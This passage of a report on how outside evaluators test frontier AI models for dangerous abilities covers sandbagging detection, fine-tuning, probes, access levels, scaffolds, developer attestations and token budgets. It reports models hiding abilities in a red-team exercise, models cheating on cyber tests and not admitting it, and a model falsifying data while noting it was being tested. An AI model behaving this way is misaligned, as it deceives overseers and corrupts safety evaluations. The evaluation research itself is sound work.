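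Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. When the red team trained odd habits into Baobab and Maple, the models' scores on the hacking challenges fell by about ten points. A tester who damaged a model this way could mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

The unlearning experiments raise a similar doubt, because some of the fine-tuning used biology papers and could have retaught the models some of the lost knowledge. But a single training step seems too little to teach so much, which suggests the models had kept most of it. Testers could check by training on text unrelated to biology. If the score still recovers, the training can't have supplied the answers.

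Testers can also give the same training to a reference model they trust. If the suspect model gains 40 points and the reference gains 10, roughly 30 points need some other explanation. The reference should be about as capable as the suspect model, because a much weaker one may learn less from the same example. Testers may struggle to find such a model when they are examining the most capable one in the world.

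Testers may also struggle to find correct examples to train the model on. The blue team could copy answers from a stronger model, but testers of a new frontier model may need human experts to write them, and for some dangerous tasks no expert knows the answer. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem if the testers can score attempts automatically, but the model must succeed occasionally for there to be anything to reward.

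Whether testers should count abilities that a model learned through fine-tuning depends on who else could fine-tune it. If customers can fine-tune the model, or anyone can download it, an attacker could add the same ability with the same few examples, so the fine-tuned score is relevant. If the developer keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, customers can use only the abilities that prompts bring out, so testers should try harder to separate hidden abilities from new ones. Even then, the fine-tuned score indicates what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

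### Looking inside the model

Testers with access to activations can look for concealment directly. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. The blue team trained its probes by telling each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and recording how the activations differed.

The probes gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests, even though its transcripts looked innocent. They were probably the blue team's most accurate method in the first phase, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. The team had some reason for caution, since the probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives. On Oak, the probes failed a basic check, because their scores did not rise when the team told the model to do badly on purpose.

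A probe is therefore better for helping testers decide where to look than for proving that a model is sandbagging. The contest rules also banned the red team from training its models to evade this kind of detection, but a dishonest developer could do so.

Gradients make prompting more effective, because testers can calculate which changes to a prompt are likely to work. Testers can also tamper with the activations while the model is running. Che and colleagues found that models more vulnerable to this tampering tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks too. They predicted a model's worst result under input attacks from its results on other input attacks, and adding tampering results raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. This modest gain could help testers decide where more prompting would be worthwhile.

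A copy of the weights mainly lets testers use any method without asking the developer to build an interface for it, and repeat the test years later. But if the developer runs white-box operations on its own servers, testers can take most of the same measurements without holding a file that someone could steal.

### The security objection

Developers have good reason to worry about deeper access. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its language model LLaMA, and the model's weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Even token probabilities can reveal trade secrets, because someone who collects enough of them can work out parts of a model's internal design.

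Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) mapped these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had funding from Google. Their matrix rates most combinations of access type and security risk as low, medium or high. The risks include theft of the model, tampering and stolen passwords.

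Permission to change a model's internals ranked as the most dangerous type of access overall. Querying the model and seeing evaluation results ranked as the least dangerous, although a competitor can still use the model's answers to train a copy. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after a test make every type of access more dangerous.

This ranking is awkward for testers because fine-tuning, the most useful way to check a low score, counts as changing the internals, which is the category that worries security experts most. But that category is very broad. It includes planting a hidden flaw in the model that customers use, which testers could not do if they fine-tuned a separate copy and the developer deleted it afterwards. They could still misuse or leak the copy, and the AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluators' work may produce systems more dangerous than the ones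 they received.

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and note that some of the threats are still theoretical. They left government regulators out of their study, so the ratings may not fit a state institute with its own security rules. UK AISI, for example, limits sensitive material to named groups of staff and uses code names for companies and tests.

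### Giving access without giving the model away

Developers can reduce these risks with structured access, in which testers work through an interface that allows only certain operations. For fine-tuning, testers would upload their examples, the developer would train a private copy of the model on its own servers, and the testers would query that copy without receiving its weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend running this training in an isolated environment and preventing testers from exporting data.

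Testers who work through a developer's interface can do only what it allows. A commercial fine-tuning service might reject the dangerous examples a tester needs, or offer only one training method. The developer may also be able to see everything testers upload, including private test questions, and could train future models on them.

This creates a conflict over record-keeping. RUSI recommends logging and reviewing testers' sessions, while the AI Security Institute wants guarantees against logging so that its tests stay secret. A reasonable compromise would be to record who used the system, when, and for which operations, without storing the questions or answers. But the developer would then be less likely to notice a tester asking for help with a real attack, so the two sides might need a third party to hold the full records.

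Testers can also work on the developer's premises, using the company's own machines under supervision. This makes it harder to take anything away and may let testers use methods that no interface supports. But it takes staff time on both sides, limits testers to the tools and computers on site, and makes it harder for them to hide their methods from the developer. A short visit also leaves little time to follow up on a surprising result.

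A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. It could protect both the developer's and the testers' secrets. The developer would put in the model, the testers would put in their questions, and only results that both had agreed to release would come out. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become easier to operate and more efficient at large computations before developers can rely on them at scale. They add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. For now, an enclave is probably more practical for a short set of questions than for hundreds of 20-hour agent runs.

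### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make it easier to describe what testers received. They match each level to a standard in the EU Code of Practice.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might be suitable | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only variants, and control over classifiers | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
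| AL2 | Adds unfiltered fine-tuning, sampling settings, token probabilities and classifier responses | Models with significant jumps in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | Adds all activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, and full access to classifiers | Step changes in capability, when release depends on the result | More innovative |

Each level also specifies what information testers should receive and how long they should have. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more. Outside testers had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so by this definition their access did not reach even AL1, regardless of how much of the model they could see.

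The match with the Code is the proposers' own interpretation. They consider AL1 the minimum that signatories need to provide, but warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They think developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks. Companies have already given some outsiders most of the model access AL2 requires, including fine-tuning and token probabilities.

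AL3 is more speculative. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed a confidential trial. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues described decisions about access as ad hoc and mentioned no such pilot. The workshops behind their RUSI paper included people from frontier AI companies, but they were mapping security risks rather than surveying past tests, so the omission is weak evidence that no pilot had taken place. Someone may also have run one since.

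The labels already vary between papers. Hurel and colleagues adopted Charnock and colleagues' three levels, but moved a model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2 and added the weights themselves to AL3. If a developer says it provided AL2 access, a reader should still ask which operations the testers could carry out.

### Choosing how deep to go

Testers should usually start with prompting, and they can stop there if it reveals the dangerous ability. UK AISI did not need to look inside GPT-6.2 Astra to establish that it could break through the Zero Energy network. Prompting may also be enough for a minor update to a model that was far below a threshold, especially if the reasoning traces show no sign of broken tools or hidden refusals.

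Deeper access is most valuable when a low score would lead the developer to release a model with weaker safeguards. In that case, fine-tuning is usually the best next step. Probes are worth adding if testers suspect concealment, or if fine-tuning produces a gain they can't explain.

The testers should prepare before the window opens. They can collect correct examples for each type of test, try the training on a public model to see how much an ordinary model gains, and confirm that the developer's interface works with agent tasks. The blue team's failure to catch Oak shows the risk of having to fit this set-up in alongside everything else.

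If the developer refuses to allow fine-tuning, the testers can ask its staff to run the training for them. The testers would supply the examples and withhold the final test questions until the training is finished. To check that the staff had trained the model properly, the testers could ask them to password-lock a copy of it and apply the same training to that copy. If the training fails to recover the locked ability, then finding no hidden ability in the real model is very weak evidence that none exists.

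## Relying on the developer's tools, prompts and documents

In every pre-release test, testers rely to some extent on the company they are checking, because only the developer can run an unreleased model and only its staff know how they built it. Asking those staff to train a model for the test is one example. Most of what the developer supplies helps testers find dangerous abilities, but it also gives the developer some influence over the result.

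| What the developer supplies | What testers lose without it | What independence they lose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the model | Any chance to test before release | The developer decides which operations are possible and may see what testers do |
| Scaffold | Tools that suit the way the developer trained the model | Testers look for abilities only in the ways the developer thought of |
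| Recommended prompts and settings | Days spent finding settings the developer already knows | Poor advice lowers both sides' scores together |
| System prompt | The behaviour that customers will see | Testers may miss what the model does under other instructions |
| Description of safeguards | Time, and a way to tell a blocked answer from a failed one | Testers may concentrate on weaknesses the developer already knows about |
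| Internal test results | Something to compare a surprising score with | Testers may explain away a result that disagrees |
| Computing credit | Longer runs and more attempts | Testers have a reason to stay on good terms with the company |

The interface to a model can affect a test in ways that testers don't choose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the interface could not return several candidate answers to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR compensated by allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and found that the model's performance improved little beyond 5 million.

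Testers can also depend on developers for computing credit. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. If a company withdrew them, that work could suffer along with METR's evaluations.

### One model, two scaffolds

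The scaffold is the hardest of these items to decide about, because changing it can affect a score more than updating the model. The clearest example is from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. The score measures how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so a score of 62.7% does not mean that the model completed 62.7% of the levels.

The foundation ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the "Standard" scaffold and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter". The Standard scaffold gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models.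 It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises conversations that have grown too long (compaction).

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. ARC Prize ran six settings with each scaffold, which cost about $359,000 in total, or about 3.6% of CAISI's annual allocation. A government tester without free credit might therefore have to leave out some combinations.

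OpenAI had found the likely cause two months earlier, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra on non-public games support its explanation.

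The same gap misled people who compared the two models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard scaffold. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

### What the gap means for tests of dangerous abilities

If a test of hacking ability had the same gap, and the testers had set 80% as the score indicating a capability threshold, the model would fall below the threshold with one scaffold and above it with the other. The higher score would be the right one to use, because the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any paying customer, including an attacker, can call.

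A careful safety tester would probably lose less performance than ARC Prize's figures suggest. ARC Prize deliberately kept its Standard scaffold minimal to compare companies' models on equal terms, whereas a safety tester tries to get the best performance from a model. METR (2024) advised evaluators to give a model the best available scaffold and tools, though it described its guidelines as reasoned guesses. ARC Prize's games also depend heavily on remembering what happened many moves ago. Retained reasoning wouldn't help a model answer a single chemistry question, but it could matter a great deal in a 32-step attack on a network.

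Studies of programming tasks have found that the choice of scaffold affects scores by very different amounts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. It also cites a leaderboard on which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to almost 48 points. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that scores differed by at most 8 points across two recent models, but the cost of tokens differed 40-fold. A tester with a fixed token budget could therefore run out when using the more expensive of two equally good scaffolds, and record failures that more tokens would have prevented.

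The developer's scaffold is not always better. METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's scaffold and less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's own programming scaffold. METR could not run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, but it suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different way of working. Sometimes a third party's scaffold does best. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had earlier scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level with a scaffold that Nvidia built.

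Scaffolds also affect whether a model misbehaves. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the production scaffold and system prompt instead of OpenAI's research set-up. That figure comes from the developer and applies to one test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) measured milder problems, such as bias and flattery, and found that a scaffold could make them better or worse. To learn how customers' agents will behave, a tester therefore needs the production system prompt, but also needs to try other prompts, because customers can build their own agents.

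### Why agreement can mislead

A tester who builds a scaffold from scratch may get a score that is too low, as METR did when it tested o1 without knowing the model's tool formats. Borrowing the developer's scaffold may also lead to a low score if the developer's staff overlooked something. The tester's result will then match the developer's, which will look like independent confirmation.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the testers start out thinking that a model is as likely as not to have a dangerous ability. Any one scaffold misses the ability 30% of the time when it is there, and never reports it when it is not. If the developer and the testers both find nothing, and their scaffolds fail for unrelated reasons, the probability that the model has the ability is

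$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3^2}{0.5 \times 0.3^2 + 0.5} \approx 0.08$$

If they use the same scaffold and it fails for both of them or neither, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5} \approx 0.23$$

The developer's result alone would have shown the same thing, so the second test added nothing. Real cases fall in between, because testers who borrow a scaffold will still use some of their own tasks and prompts. The problem affects only low scores, since a success shows that the model can do the task, whoever wrote the scaffold.

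The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims and add "robust methodological independence". These purposes call for different scaffolds, because testers should copy the developer's set-up exactly to confirm that it reported its results honestly, but depart from that set-up to find out whether the developer missed something.

Readers often can't tell which of these a tester did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes cyber tests that the security company ran with OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These successes are strong evidence of ability. Irregular found no successes on the hardest challenges, but it did not name the scaffold, so it is hard to know how much that result adds to OpenAI's own testing.

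### How much information to ask for

The AEF-1 standard, which members of the AI Evaluator Forum developed for outside evaluations, requires enough technical access to assess the particular features under test. The access testers should receive therefore depends on the claim they are checking. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks and helped write the standard, applies it by testing a pre-release version of a model that is as close as possible to the one customers will get, including its tools and reasoning settings.

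Charnock and colleagues offer a more detailed list, with three levels of disclosure.

| Subject | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings, tool configurations | Design of the scaffold |
| Internal tests | Statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes, margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of measures and known weaknesses | Error rates and blocking thresholds | Direct access to the classifiers |
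| Training data | Excluded topics, included dual-use topics | Share of dual-use material | Detailed breakdown of the contents |

They place the design of the scaffold at the highest level because it can contain trade secrets. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that testers need part of that design much sooner. A developer can tell testers to retain reasoning and use compaction without revealing how either works, and OpenAI now gives this advice publicly. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI also gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex.

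### Attestations and METR's evaluation of GPT-5

At the minimal level, testers learn about a developer's internal tests only through attestations. METR relied on some of these when it evaluated GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" and, according to Charnock and colleagues, confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

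METR left the checklist's exact wording out of its public report. Lucas Sato of METR said in a forum comment that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for that model. METR noted there that its work on GPT-5 had also relied on OpenAI's assertions about expected abilities, training pressures, elicitation and the means available to the model. The later summary is a good guide to the kind of information OpenAI confirmed for GPT-5, though the answers may have differed.

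| What OpenAI stated about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | What METR could check | What would change if it were untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities | Whether scores fitted the trend and the reasoning showed deliberate failure | The measured ability would be too low |
| Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | The reasoning, but not the training | Innocent-looking reasoning would be weak evidence of honesty |
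| OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically | Whether the scaffolds METR tried beat its own | The score, and any forecast based on it, would be too low |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results | Benchmark scores that OpenAI shared | METR might have reached a different conclusion |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | Nothing, by testing the model | The model might have had a chance to tamper with the evidence |

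METR stated that it had not independently verified these answers and assumed they were true.

Some of METR's other evidence depended on the same answers. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. If OpenAI's training had taught the model to hide its intentions, the review could have missed deliberate underperformance. A wrong answer from OpenAI about its training could therefore have made the review unreliable too.

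An answer can also be true but incomplete. METR projected that, in the worst case, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of about 13.4 hours by April 2026. It considered anything below 20 hours too little for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. A technique that raised performance by half, and raised the projection in proportion, would have used up that margin:

$$13.4 \times 1.5 \approx 20 \text{ hours}$$

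OpenAI had confirmed only that it had shared techniques known to improve performance "drastically", so its staff could honestly have decided that a 50% gain did not count. The example shows why the wording of an attestation matters, although METR did not claim that models become dangerous at exactly 20 hours. Testers can set a numerical threshold instead, for example by asking about any technique that raises a score by more than 10%.

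Testers should also ask who answered the questions and whom that person consulted. A company's statement that it knows of no contrary evidence is weak assurance if whoever wrote it never asked the team that ran the relevant experiment. Attestations should be dated and include a promise to tell the testers if an answer changes before release.

A specific question is still better than a general assurance, because a developer that wants to mislead the testers must put a false statement in writing. Attestations can't rule out such a lie, though. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance and say that auditors can rule out serious deception only at the highest. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible.

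Confidential information can also limit what testers may say. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. The model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust, but still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review concerned confidentiality and changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

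### Using the developer's help without depending on it

Testers can accept most of this help and still limit the damage if some of it is wrong.

1. **Test with both scaffolds.** In the earlier example, 30 tasks with ten attempts each took 120 hours. Trying the second scaffold on ten of those tasks would add 40 hours. If one scaffold does much better, the testers should find out which feature accounts for the gap and add it to the other. They should base their estimate of the model's ability on the higher score.
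2. **Keep tuning tasks apart from scored tasks.** The developer may already have tuned its scaffold on public benchmarks, so the scored tasks should be ones that neither side has used for tuning.
3. **Ask for raw transcripts of the developer's own tests.** The testers should choose which ones to read, at random, since a developer could select the runs that support its case. A table of scores would hide faults such as a broken tool.
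4. **Repeat a sample of the developer's results.** This step should use the developer's scaffold and settings, because its purpose is to check the reporting.
5. **Record every item taken on trust.** For each one, the testers should note who supplied it, whether anyone checked it, and which conclusion would fail if it were wrong. METR (2026) did something similar in its review of an Anthropic risk report, where it tried to mark the places in which non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

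A small sample is often enough for the fourth step. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 12% of 200 tasks, and the testers run 40 of them, chosen at random, once each. They should expect about five successes, and anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. If the true rate were 12%, they would see twelve or more less than once in 500 checks, so that result would give them good reason to ask how the developer got its figure. If the numbers match, the testers have confirmed that the developer reported its test accurately, but not that its scaffold brought out the model's full ability.

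Testers can't do all of this in a five-day window. They should probably prioritize the second scaffold if the developer's score is close to a threshold, and the transcripts if the score is far below the threshold, because a fault that explains a very low score is usually easy to see.

### Keeping tests secret from the developer

A developer that keeps testers' private tasks could train future models on them. This could happen by accident, for instance if the developer automatically collects customers' conversations and nobody excludes the testers' accounts. Its staff could also adjust a classifier to block the exact prompts in a safeguard test, which would improve the result without making the product much safer.

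The AI Security Institute wants guarantees against logging, but it accepts that developers need to know enough about a test to trust the result and fix the problems it reveals. It says it is still working out how much to share. One approach is to give the developer a few examples of each failure and save the remaining tasks for testing the next model.

A useful guarantee would cover the testers' prompts and uploaded files, as well as the model's answers and reasoning. It would rule out using this material for training, name the staff who could see it in an emergency, and set a date for deleting anything the servers have to store.

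A ban on storage can change how testers must connect to the model. With OpenAI's interface, the simplest way to retain the model's reasoning is to send the identifier of the previous response, but this requires OpenAI's servers to store the earlier part of the conversation. If storage is off, the interface can instead return encrypted reasoning, which the testers' software sends back with the next request. Testers who want a ban on storage should set this up before the testing window opens so that they don't accidentally lose the reasoning.

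Tests of misuse monitoring need an exception to the guarantee that the developer's systems won't examine testers' conversations, because the developer can't detect misuse in conversations its systems don't examine. Testers can use separate accounts for these tests and keep their most sensitive tasks off those accounts.

A non-logging guarantee is also an attestation, but it protects the testers, who have few ways to check it. They can plant invented facts in some of their tasks and see whether a later model knows them. They can also give each new model a mix of old tasks and new ones of similar difficulty. If its scores improve much more on the old tasks, the developer may have trained on them. Neither check would reveal that an employee had read the tests.

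## Checking a developer's finding that a model is below a threshold

A developer that finds its model below a capability threshold can release it with lighter safeguards. If the finding is wrong, a dangerous model reaches the public with too little protection. Outside testers can disprove such a finding much more easily than they can prove it.

Government testers can disprove a developer's finding that a model is below a threshold with one sound demonstration. If the model breaks into a well-protected system on its own, for example, its earlier failures don't matter. If the model fails every time, its failures support the finding only to the extent that the test would have detected the ability if the model had it. A short testing window, an unfinished checkpoint, refusals, weak prompts and a poorly matched scaffold all make detection less likely.

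### Checking a success

Testers have to check successes too, because a model can pass a test without having the ability it measures. UK AISI has begun to look for cheating, meaning actions outside the task's scope, in its cyber tests. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

A model may also recall an answer from its training. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In one task, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different published one and used it to run its own code. OpenAI thinks this kind of recall may have inflated Astra's 100% score.

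Before relying on a success, testers should read the transcript, confirm that the target had its normal protections, and try the model on a target that can't have been in its training data. These checks are usually less work than interpreting a failure.

### What a run of failures leaves open

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all $n$ of its attempts. The 95% upper bound on its success rate per attempt is

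$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

A model with a higher success rate than this would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

These illustrative figures assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If each attempt takes 20 hours and the tester can run 50 at once, 299 attempts at one task take 120 hours. That is as long as the entire 30-task test in the earlier schedule, so testers can't make that many attempts at every task.

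Attackers can also keep trying. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Yet a tester who ran the same model ten times would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. The calculation fits an attacker who practises on a private copy of some software, where failures have few consequences. It fits less well where a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up weeks of laboratory work.

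More attempts reduce only the uncertainty that comes from chance. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. With so many runs, chance could hardly have distorted the rate. But Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Similarly, 299 failures at a dangerous task are little evidence that a model lacks the ability if the scaffold was broken in all of them.

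### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Someone judging a below-threshold determination wants to know how likely the model is to be over the threshold after a clean result. As in the earlier example of two scaffolds, this depends on how likely it seemed beforehand, $q$, and on the share of over-threshold models that the test would catch, $c$. If the test never raises a false alarm, the answer is

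$$\frac{q(1-c)}{q(1-c) + (1-q)}$$

| Share of over-threshold models the test catches | Chance beforehand 20% | Chance beforehand 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 9% | 29% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9% |

The inputs are again assumptions, chosen to show how the result depends on them. If the chance that a model is over the threshold is 20% before testing, a developer that wants the remaining chance to be below 5% after a negative result needs a test that catches at least 79% of over-threshold models. If the chance is 50% before testing, a test that catches 90% leaves a remaining chance of about 9%, the same as the weaker test left when starting from 20%.

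False alarms mainly make positive results less reliable. If a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold before testing, and the test flags 90% of models over the threshold and 5% of those below it, a flagged model has an 82% chance of being over. Checking the transcripts can raise that figure a great deal.

Testers rarely know $c$. They can estimate it by running the same test on an older model known to have the ability, or on a password-locked copy of the new one. Either method can overestimate $c$, because the ability may be harder to elicit from the next dangerous model than from the ones they practised on. But even a rough estimate is better than letting readers assume that the test would have caught everything.

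### How the token budget affects the result

A token budget is the amount of text a model may read and produce in one attempt at a task. If it is too small, the test may have almost no chance of detecting a dangerous ability.

UK AISI measured how many steps of its 32-step simulated network attack each model completed on average as it used more tokens, up to 100 million for most of the newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, second only to Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI found that the models kept making progress across the token budgets it tested. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to get further with more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, also found no plateau.

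UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the simulated attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. Suppose a model finishes it in 30% of runs with 100 million tokens, as the first Mythos Preview checkpoint did. Ten runs at that budget have a 97% chance of including at least one success. If the tester stops each run at 10 million tokens, the chance is close to zero. Ten failures at the lower budget would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the model can finish the attack, and a tester who thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance it could should still put the chance at about 20%.

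Small token budgets distort other cyber tests too. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon, measured here at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to 14. The institute attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for a threshold about carrying out a whole attack.

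UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, gives an example of how a small token budget could hide that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The institute found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, which would be about 5.4 in this example. If the testers had set the threshold at 50% and the trend continued, the model would reach it at about 650 million tokens.

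An attacker could afford such a run. UK AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. If costs rose in proportion, a run with 650 million tokens would cost about $130 on average. Extrapolating this far is risky, because the trend has to flatten at some point, and the institute says its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

More tokens don't help on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A low budget is therefore a smaller problem for a test of biology questions than for a simulated attack.

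A flat curve can also mislead. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of actions. Suppose a model has 100 million tokens but may take only 200 actions. Its score may stop rising at 20 million tokens because it has run out of actions.

Testers should report scores at several budgets, along with every other limit on the runs. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks.

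### From a score to a threshold

Someone has to decide which score counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help before even a reliable score can show whether a model is over a threshold.

OpenAI tested Astra against its High threshold for biology, which concerns help to novices. It assumed that a main obstacle for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. It used four sets of questions as proxies for that skill and set a passing score for each based on human experts' results.

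| Test | OpenAI's passing score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Counting refusals as correct answers gives a cautious upper estimate. Counting them this way changed the result of the third test, so Astra passed three instead of two. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and said that laboratory studies with people might change that conclusion.

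The human baselines are fairly weak. The passing score for the last test is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends mostly on how the few best experts did.

Comparing a model with experts also does little to rule out that it could help a novice. A model that does worse than a good virologist may still know far more than a beginner with a search engine. Astra's 41% on published protocols is below the expert level, but it would be poor evidence that a novice gains nothing from the model. A human uplift study would measure that gain directly. The AI Security Institute suggests using such studies to find the level of capability that is worrying, and then tracking that level with cheaper automated tests.

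Proxies can also overstate a model's ability, since a model may answer questions well but give poor guidance over months of laboratory work. The institute says that testers need to validate their proxies with evidence and expert advice. Until they do, a score below the threshold shows only that the model scored below a number someone thought was reasonable.

### Ruling out an ability with easier tasks

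Limited tests can sometimes give strong support to a below-threshold determination. Suppose a dangerous project requires several steps, and the model can't do one of them even with everything it needs to begin. The model then can't complete the project on its own. In terms of probabilities,

$$P(\text{whole project}) \le P(\text{any one necessary step})$$

so a tester who shows that the model succeeds at one step less than 1% of the time has shown the same for the whole project.

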